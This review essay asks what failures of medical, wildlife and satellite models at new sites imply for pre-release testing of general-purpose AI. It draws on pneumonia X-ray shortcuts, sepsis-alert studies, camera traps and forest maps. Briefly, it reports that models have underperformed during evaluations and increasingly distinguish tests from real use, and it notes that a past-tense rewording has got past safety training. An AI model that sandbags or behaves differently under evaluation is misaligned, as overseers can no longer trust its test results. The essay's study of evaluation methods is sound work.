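# What multi-site validation failures imply for pre-deployment evaluation of general-purpose AI

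## How models are tested before use, and what a site is

Suppose a company offers a regional hospital a model that uses an ultrasound scan and a few facts about the patient to estimate how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The company has published a good accuracy figure for the model, but the figure comes from tests at large cancer centres. The regional hospital sees different patients, may use a different make of scanner, and may take the measurements differently. Before relying on the model, the hospital has to decide whether it will be as accurate there as the published figure.

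Developers of general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, face a similar problem. Before release, they test each new model to assess its abilities, behaviour and risks (pre-deployment evaluation), but people may then use it in ways that differ from the tests. Medical statisticians already have terms for this kind of problem, though they do not all use them in the same way.

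### Sites and kinds of validation

A site is a setting where people use a model and whose data share local features, such as a hospital, a region, or the location of a wildlife camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) trace such shifts in medicine to three causes: patients differ from place to place, so do the ways staff and machines measure them, and both change over time. In one study of ovarian tumours, the distributions of patient age and tumour size differed even among Italian cancer centres.

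A model's in-distribution score is its score on new data from the same sources that researchers used to build it. Medical authors call this kind of test internal validation. Researchers often split one dataset at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to describing the two parts as independent. No patient appears in both, but both come from one source, so any local peculiarity that the model has picked up will help it in the test too.

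External validation, in the strict sense, means testing a finished model on data from sites that played no part in building it. Many authors also use the term for a test on later patients at the same hospital, which is better called temporal validation. In *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model*, for example, the developers built their model on 7,864 births between 2002 and 2021 and tested it on 4,441 births between 2022 and 2025, all at one referral centre. The two groups shared protocols, equipment and a patient population, and the developers acknowledge that the model's performance elsewhere is unknown.

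Strict external tests can be scarce. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of models for use after diabetes in pregnancy, covers 103 models, of which only 12 had been externally validated. Nine of those 12 had been tested only on patients from another period at the same centre. Nobody outside the original teams had validated any of the 12, which is a separate weakness because who runs a test does not determine whose data it uses.

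Prospective validation means testing a model on new cases as they occur, after its developers have stopped changing it. Unlike a temporal test, which can use old records from a different period, it requires patients who have not yet arrived. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues describe a practical form, called silent mode, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. The hospital runs the model on its current patients, records the output, and compares it with what doctors later establish about each patient.

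Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to do local validation, which means testing a model at the site of use, before every deployment and at intervals afterwards. They object that researchers doing external validation pick datasets because they are available, then treat a pass on one or a few of them as proof that the model works in general. Some models arguably should not work everywhere. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital depends on how each hospital delivers care, and Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of one that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

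Collins and colleagues see more value in external validation. They hold that each good result at a new site makes success at an untested one more likely, though never certain. But they too want a separate validation for each target population, meaning the full set of cases to which the tester wants a result to apply. Both camps, along with Van Calster and colleagues, would have the regional hospital test the model on local patients first.

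### What an accuracy figure measures

The company's published figure is probably an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which medical papers also call the c-statistic. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.1, the patient with cancer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

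To act on a model's ranking, doctors need a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. Three further measures describe the model's performance at that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alarm. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what a doctor looking at an alarm wants to know.

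Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is, so it can vary between sites that differ only in that respect. In the study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The table shows results for a hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 1,000 patients at each kind of centre.

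| Per 1,000 patients | Cancer centres | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours | 260 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 208 | 80 |
| Benign tumours | 740 | 900 |
| False alarms | 74 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 74% | 47% |

With the same model and threshold, about three in four alarms are correct at the cancer centres, but more than half are false at the other centres. These figures are optimistic because the table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both kinds of centre. In the real study, every model ranked patients better at the cancer centres (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93).

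Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. If a model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe this problem in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. At the start of the period, it predicted 5.6% deaths against 4.1% observed. By the end, it predicted 7.6% against 2.8%, overstating the average risk almost threefold, which the AUROC alone would not have revealed.

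### General-purpose models and the tests they go through

The tumour model performs one task, whereas a general-purpose model is released for many uses that its developer has not fixed in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The software that lets a model plan, use tools and remember is called its scaffold. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and surrounding software, and customers may well build a different one.

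Most tests of ability are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as graduate-level science questions or bugs to fix in real software. Behavioural safety tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5 for misaligned actions such as deceiving people and cooperating with misuse. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI systems act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

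The results can affect commercial decisions. Because Claude Mythos Preview's abilities had jumped so far, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make it generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Developers publish much of this testing in documents called system cards.

### Estimating a rate and searching for the worst case

A system card usually includes both tests that estimate how often something will happen in use and tests meant to find the worst the model can do. Both can produce a percentage, and it is easy to mistake one kind of percentage for the other.

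OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains examples of both. To test the worst case, OpenAI used automated attackers that converse with the model, study its refusals and change their approach. When an attacker has *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the model would pass 99% of the time against one attempt, but only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) against 100. An attacker that learns from each refusal should succeed more often. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ordinary conversations go wrong.

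An estimate of that kind requires test cases that resemble production traffic, meaning the real requests a released model receives and its responses to them. The closest example in the card is a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison has a defined population, but a hospital statistician would ask how closely one company's internal coding tasks resemble anyone else's.

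Some tests fit neither aim neatly. OpenAI built one set of safety benchmarks from difficult conversations in real use, choosing cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The selection is deliberately skewed, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such a set is useful for comparing a new model with an old one on hard cases, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, just as a clinic's referred patients cannot be used to estimate how common a disease is in the town.

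A change of site affects the two aims differently. A rate is an average over some mix of cases, and a new site brings a new mix. A failure that a red team has found is stronger evidence. If the model once gave usable help with a weapon, it is capable of doing so, whatever its average behaviour with other users, although a filter in the surrounding system might block the answer. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because the results of red-teaming depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use.

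### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, describe an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They name three limitations of current testing methods.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut and score too high. Scores can also be too low, since models in some experiments have underperformed during evaluations, and models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use. These are faults in the test itself. A shortcut that works only on multiple-choice questions would mislead a developer even if every user worked in the same place, so testing at more sites would not necessarily fix the problem.

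Benchmark scores alone also fail to predict how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. This looks much like a site failure, because somebody adapts a product for a particular audience and the published score does not reflect the damage. But the model itself changed here, not only its users. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in more than 300,000 real interactions. The study shows that such responses occur, but without a rate it cannot show how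 wide the gap is between benchmark results and behaviour in use.

The last limitation is that nobody can anticipate every way a model will fail, because people use general-purpose models for too many things and small changes in wording can matter. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The tumour model's developers can at least describe their target population, women with an ovarian tumour, and find such patients at another hospital, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no defined set of future cases to sample from.

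That difference also makes the hospital's remedy hard for a developer to apply. A hospital can run the model silently on its own patients for a few months and then decide whether to use it. A developer releases one model to many settings at once, and when use is open-ended, it is not obvious what counts as a single site. However, general-purpose models learn from far broader data than any hospital model, which might remove some of the local weaknesses that external validation exposes. The question is therefore which lessons from models that failed at new sites apply to testing general-purpose models before release.

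## Studies that tested medical models at new hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that read chest X-rays still worked on images from outside hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a research hospital; Mount Sinai Hospital in New York; and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained three models to detect signs of pneumonia: one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both. They used no Indiana images for training, so Indiana could serve as an outside test for all three models.

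| Training images | AUROC on new images from the same source | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

All five results at outside hospitals are lower than the matching results at the training hospitals. The difference is statistically significant in three cases: the NIH-trained network tested at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai-trained network tested at NIH, and the pooled network tested in Indiana. The other two cases are weak evidence that performance did not drop. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH-trained network there is wide, from 0.644 to 0.807.

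The pooled network in the table had an AUROC of 0.931 on images from the two hospitals mixed together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The separate scores were about the same as those of networks trained on a single hospital. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from NIH. If you draw one image with pneumonia and one without from the mixture, the first usually comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so recognising the hospital is usually enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking the images by hospital alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

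### How a hospital marker becomes a shortcut

Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty, perhaps because of differences in image processing or compression.

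To test whether a pneumonia network would use such clues, they built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all the patients had pneumonia. In the balanced set, the rate was 5% at both hospitals. In the most lopsided set, it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, so 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai. The 19,000 patients without pneumonia were split almost evenly, with 9,010 from Mount Sinai and 9,990 from NIH.

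A network could learn nothing about lungs and still reach an AUROC of about 0.76 by giving every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, about 52% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and the network ranks them correctly. About 47% of the time, both are from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. These cases contribute about 0.52 and 0.24 to the AUROC. Training adjusts a network to fit the labels, and the hospital predicts these labels well, so nothing in training discourages the rule. On the Indiana images, the rule would score 0.5 because they all have the same origin.

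The real networks had also learned something about lungs, but their scores changed in the predicted direction. The network trained on the balanced set scored 0.739 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. The network trained on the imbalanced set scored 0.899 and 0.641. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap, so the increase at the training hospitals is more certain than the decrease in Indiana. A developer who chose between these networks by their scores at the training hospitals would have picked the one that scored lower in Indiana.

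In shortcut learning, a network relies on a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when conditions change. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits Geirhos and colleagues with formalising the idea. The problem appeared again during the pandemic. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on images from sources seen in training but performed poorly on images from new sources.

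A model trained and used at a single hospital may also rely on shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used portable scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the visible differences only when they later looked through the images by hand.

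Even the outputs of much larger models can reveal which hospital an image came from. Pathology foundation models learn from huge collections of tissue images and then serve as a base for many diagnostic tasks. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), de Jong and colleagues could predict the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy from the outputs of nine out of ten such models. This does no harm if the diagnostic models built on them ignore the information. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether they do. They trained classifiers on top of six foundation models and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, but not in the test data, which had no such link. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, although two models that had learned from text as well as images held up well on one breast cancer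 dataset. A standard statistical correction for hospital effects made the overall score worse in 34 of 48 combinations. The setup was artificial, with two hospitals per task and, at the extreme, a perfect match between hospital and diagnosis, so it shows that classifiers built on these models can still use the hospital as a shortcut, but not how often they do so in practice.

### Chest X-ray models that held up

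Medical models do not always fail at a new hospital. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested eight chest X-ray models that different teams had trained on images from Stanford Hospital. They ran the models, without adjusting them, on 420 X-rays from NIH and compared them with radiologists on five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models averaged 0.578 and the radiologists 0.537. None of the models was significantly worse than the radiologists, and five were significantly better.

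The radiologists' scores help distinguish a failing model from a harder set of cases. For enlarged hearts, the models' average fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at NIH, while the radiologists' average fell from 0.566 to 0.492, so at least part of the models' drop probably came from the images or their labels. The models' average still fell further than the radiologists', and the comparison is imperfect because different radiologists read the two sets.

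Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that their models generalised better than the earlier pneumonia networks because larger and better datasets had become available. Their training images also all came from one place, so the models could not have learned to rely on differences between hospitals. Training at a single site cannot be the whole explanation, because the single-hospital networks that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images still did worse on Mount Sinai images, and vice versa.

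The same eight models had more trouble with phone photos of X-rays than with X-rays from a different hospital. When a doctor used a phone to photograph Stanford X-rays on a computer screen, all eight models were less accurate than on the original files, and three did significantly worse than the radiologists.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems

The X-ray studies all used stored images, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed a commercial model in live use. The model, made by the health-records software company Epic Systems, warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*,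 found that Epic's prediction tools generally had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside studies than in Epic's own. Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in 2022 and let each customer tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

Wong and colleagues collected data on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, starting when each one switched to the new version. All four had tuned the model beforehand. The model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of the septic patients.

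| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Emory and MetroHealth scored above that range, Oregon within it, and Michigan just below it. The model's results varied more than Epic's figures suggested, in both directions, rather than simply getting worse outside the developer's sites. A hospital could not have predicted its own result from those figures. The results varied even though every site tuned the model, and we cannot tell from the study how the untuned version would have done.

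A more practical problem is that one hospital's threshold cannot safely be used at another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients using Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms using Michigan's threshold of 14. Some of this difference may come from the tuning, since each health system was in effect running its own copy of the model, and a score of 30 need not mean the same thing in two copies.

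MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were less trustworthy than those in Oregon or at Emory. The formula for positive predictive value shows why:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who have sepsis and trigger an alert. The bottom line adds the share who trigger an alert without having it. For Oregon and MetroHealth:

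- Oregon: (0.60 × 0.064) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.064) + (0.12 × 0.936)] = 0.0384 ÷ 0.1507 ≈ 0.25
- MetroHealth: (0.60 × 0.018) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.018) + (0.04 × 0.982)] = 0.0108 ÷ 0.0501 ≈ 0.22

These positive predictive values differ slightly from the published 0.26 and 0.20 because the inputs are rounded. Per 10,000 patients, the model would raise about 393 false alarms at MetroHealth and about 1,123 at Oregon, so at MetroHealth it was better at not flagging patients without sepsis. But it would raise only 108 correct alarms at MetroHealth, compared with 384 at Oregon. With Oregon's sepsis rate and MetroHealth's own specificity, the positive predictive value at MetroHealth would have been about 0.51.

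Even these figures somewhat overstate the alerts' accuracy, because an alert counts as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. When Wong and colleagues checked whether individual scores were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case.

### Free text from 44 institutions

Four health systems is a small sample. *Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text* (Pandian, Vandervest and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1.6 million procedures from 44 institutions, although its task was simpler. Its models read a short description of an operation and chose one of 48 billing codes for the anaesthetic. Staff at different institutions describe the same type of operation differently. For example, "Left total knee replacement" at one institution and a longer entry containing "R TKA" at another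 belong under the same code.

The researchers built a separate model for each institution and tested it at all the others. They also pooled the data in two ways. In the first, they trained a single model on 80% of each institution's records and tested it on the remaining 20%. In the second, they trained a model on data from 43 institutions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until every institution had been left out once.

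| Training data | Test data | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One institution | Same institution | 92.5% |
| One institution | Each other institution | 72% |
| All 44 | New records from the same 44 | 87.7% |
| 43 | The institution left out | 84.6% |

Pooling raised accuracy at an unfamiliar institution by about 13 percentage points, but the pooled models still scored about 8 points below a local model tested at its own institution. The third row shows the score a developer would get by randomly splitting a large mixed dataset. It is about 3 points higher than the fourth row, which is the true external test. The overstatement was much larger in the pneumonia study, where the score fell from 0.931 to 0.815, so how much a random split overstates performance varies a lot between tasks.

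Differences in vocabulary were not the main obstacle. Running a spell-checker and then having doctors expand abbreviations by hand raised the average overlap in vocabulary between two institutions from 46% to 52%, but accuracy at other institutions rose only from 71.9% to 72.2%. Performance was more closely related to a statistical measure of how far two institutions differed in their mix of procedures and in the words they used for each one. This measure accounted for 41% of the variation in performance, compared with 16% for vocabulary overlap. At one of the institutions where models transferred badly, 93% of procedures were on children, compared with 12% overall.

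Some of a local model's advantage at its own institution may also be useless, because the model can learn the billing department's habits, including its mistakes, and get credit for repeating them. The study treated the codes each institution had billed as correct, but an earlier manual review had found about 5% of such codes to be wrong. Pandian and colleagues did not test large language models, which might handle the differences in wording better.

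### Why results differ between hospitals

Shortcuts are only one reason a model can do worse at a new hospital.

A model's AUROC can also change when a hospital treats different kinds of patients, although a different disease rate alone does not change it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic model within one health system, Mass General Brigham. For sepsis in the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Many emergency department patients are easy to rank because their conditions range from sprained ankles to organ failure. Nearly all intensive care patients are very ill, which makes them harder to tell apart. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) found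 the same tendency in X-ray models, which did worse on patients whose records already made the disease likely.

Differences in when patients developed sepsis probably explain part of the spread in AUROC that Wong and colleagues found. At Emory, 72% of septic patients developed sepsis in the emergency department, as did 60% at MetroHealth, while most in Michigan and Oregon developed it later. Michigan's lower AUROC may therefore reflect its patients more than a defect in the model.

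Hospitals also record and label data differently. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, a range nearly as wide as the one between the four health systems. Wong and colleagues used the same definition everywhere, so differing definitions do not explain the spread in their results, but they would distort a comparison between two hospitals that had each chosen their own. In the pneumonia study, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a report as positive even if it only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think that this, along with the many scans of patients too ill to leave the ward, could account for much of the 34.2% pneumonia rate that made the shortcut so effective.

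The last cause is the way staff work. Version 2 needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, and some hospitals get that test done faster than others. Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in that hour before the result was in. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% in Michigan. If we count them as missed, the share of septic patients the model caught falls from the table's 60% for both to about 54% at Emory and 42% in Michigan.

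A correct alert can still come too late to be useful. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied the first version of the Epic sepsis model in two county emergency departments in Houston (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Half of the alerts for septic patients came after the sepsis had begun. If sepsis at any time during the stay counts, 31.4% of the alerts were correct, but only 7.6% were followed by sepsis within six hours. Alerts are also less useful where doctors already act quickly. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already suspected an infection.

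The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. More varied training data might weaken a shortcut, but it will not make sepsis more common at MetroHealth or speed up the blood tests in Michigan. A test at a new site usually changes all of these things at once. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, used images from two sources that differed in hospital, disease rates, types of case, camera angle, resolution and brightness, so it treated the comparison between them as exploratory. To separate the causes, researchers need something extra, such as the balanced training sets in the pneumonia study, the radiologists in *CheXternal*, or the three definitions that Dutta and colleagues applied to the same patients.

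### Accuracy and benefit to patients

None of these studies measured whether patients did better because of a model. Dutta and colleagues stress that an accurate model does not necessarily benefit patients, and they cite only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model improved outcomes. In that study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the model. But the study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. If staff began looking harder for sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts had prevented no deaths.

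The study's definition of sepsis may hide another benefit of the model. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis the doctors then missed altogether, the study would count a false alarm. We therefore can't use it to measure how well the model finds these patients, who most need to be identified.

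Live alerts can also change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, because recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing its alerts to clinicians, but this meant their study could not measure whether the alerts help or harm patients. Most pre-deployment evaluations of general-purpose models have the same limitation, because nobody acts on the models' answers.

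## Satellite and wildlife models tested in unseen places

When a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, scanners, labels and working habits may all change at once. Wildlife cameras allow a cleaner test. Biologists fix a camera trap in one spot, and it takes a photo when it senses heat or movement. Two camera traps in the same region photograph mostly the same species, and no photographer chooses the shots, so their photos differ mostly in background, lighting and angle.

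### Near-copies in a random split

When something sets off a camera trap, it often takes a burst of pictures about a second apart, showing the same animal in front of the same bushes. Suppose every burst has three pictures, and a developer puts a random 10% of all pictures in the test set. For each test picture, there is about a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that the other two pictures from its burst are also in the test set. For the other 99% of test pictures, the model has already trained on a picture from the same burst, along with the right answer.

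Keeping each burst of photos together in either the training set or the test set removes the closest copies, but the two sets can still share a background. A fixed camera photographs the same rocks for months. If most of the animals it photographs are coyotes, a model can learn to label any image of those rocks "coyote", and it will score well on any test that uses photos from the same camera.

Maps made from satellite data have a similar problem. One square kilometre of forest usually has much the same rainfall, soil and trees as the next, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Field measurements also tend to cluster, so a randomly chosen test square usually has training squares nearby.

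### Camera traps at new locations

Earlier studies of camera-trap models had not reported results for locations outside the training data. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained networks to identify animals in images from ten cameras, used one more camera for tuning, and tested on the remaining nine. To measure in-distribution performance, they trained on even days and tested on odd days at the same ten cameras. They alternated days because splitting at a single date made the test harder, as the vegetation and the mix of animals changed with the seasons.

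| What the network saw | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counting a burst as correct if any picture in it was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The error more than doubled at new locations in every row. Cropping out most of the background halved the errors but did not shrink the relative gap between old and new locations, so the background cannot fully explain the gap. A difference in species mix is also an unlikely cause, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets.

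More pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at new locations. On cropped images, accuracy there was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Training on ten locations instead of two also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that many more than ten would narrow the gap.

Finding an animal in the picture was much less sensitive to location than identifying it. On single images, the detectors' average precision, which rewards finding animals without false alarms, was about 77% at training locations and 71% at new ones. When the detectors could use the clearest picture in each burst, both scores were about 85%. A model can therefore work at a new site on one task and fail there on a closely related one, even with the same pictures.

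Later work found a similar drop in accuracy at identifying animals. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian parks by Schneider and colleagues in which the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

### The WILDS benchmark

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten datasets to measure how much model performance drops under realistic distribution shifts. One has camera-trap images for identifying species, and two have satellite images, one for classifying land use and the other for estimating household wealth.

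| Task | Shift | Measure | In-distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Poverty mapping | New countries | Correlation with surveyed wealth | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Macro F1 averages scores across species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Each species' score combines the share of its images the model identifies with how often the model is right when it names that species. Plain accuracy on the same camera-trap images fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the images contain no animal, and a model can achieve high accuracy by labeling those and the common species correctly. A biologist monitoring an endangered animal would care more about the drop in macro F1.

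The land-use model was trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Both sets covered Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, so the test did not involve new regions. Accuracy was about 55% in the Americas and 33% in Africa, so a single global average would have hidden a large difference between regions that were both in the training data.

A model may score poorly in a new place because the place is unfamiliar or because the task is harder there. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed plants are harder for any model to count. To separate the two causes in the two satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues compared the original model with one trained partly on data from the test years or countries, and tested both on the same images. The second model did much better, so the images were not simply too hard. The radiologists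 in the chest X-ray study served a similar purpose.

The camera-trap scores come from two different groups of cameras, so comparing them depends on random assignment having made the groups about equally difficult. That assumption is a little shaky. On another random group of 32 unseen cameras, the same method gave 62.7% accuracy instead of 71.6%, partly because that group had fewer empty images.

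Three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift did not clearly improve performance on any of these tasks. But we can't use WILDS to estimate how often models fail in new places, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops in performance. They left out others where the shift did little harm, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

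### Forest biomass in central Africa

Climate researchers use maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees above ground, to estimate how much carbon forests hold. Two widely used maps showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although both came from models with good validation scores. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) suspected that the validation was flawed.

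The study used measurements of 11.8 million trees from more than 190,000 plots in five countries, averaged over squares one kilometre wide. Removing squares with too few plots, recent forest loss or other problems left 28,225. The study then trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

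They then tested it by cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the others. They did this once with the squares split at random into ten parts, and once with the squares split into 44 geographical clusters, each up to 150 km across. The table gives the error in tonnes per hectare and R², here the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

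| Test | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographical clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Guessing the average everywhere | – | 82 |

Compared with a simple guess, the model appears to cut error by 31% under the random split but cuts it by about 5% under the spatial split.

To see how the score depended on distance, Ploton and colleagues tested one square at a time and removed all training squares within a chosen radius. When they removed no neighbours, R² was 0.50. With a 50 km radius it was about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was close to zero. Measured biomass in one square is correlated with biomass in others up to about 120 km away, so the model's apparent skill disappeared at roughly the distance where this correlation ends. The team also discarded test squares whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar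 conditions do not explain the drop.

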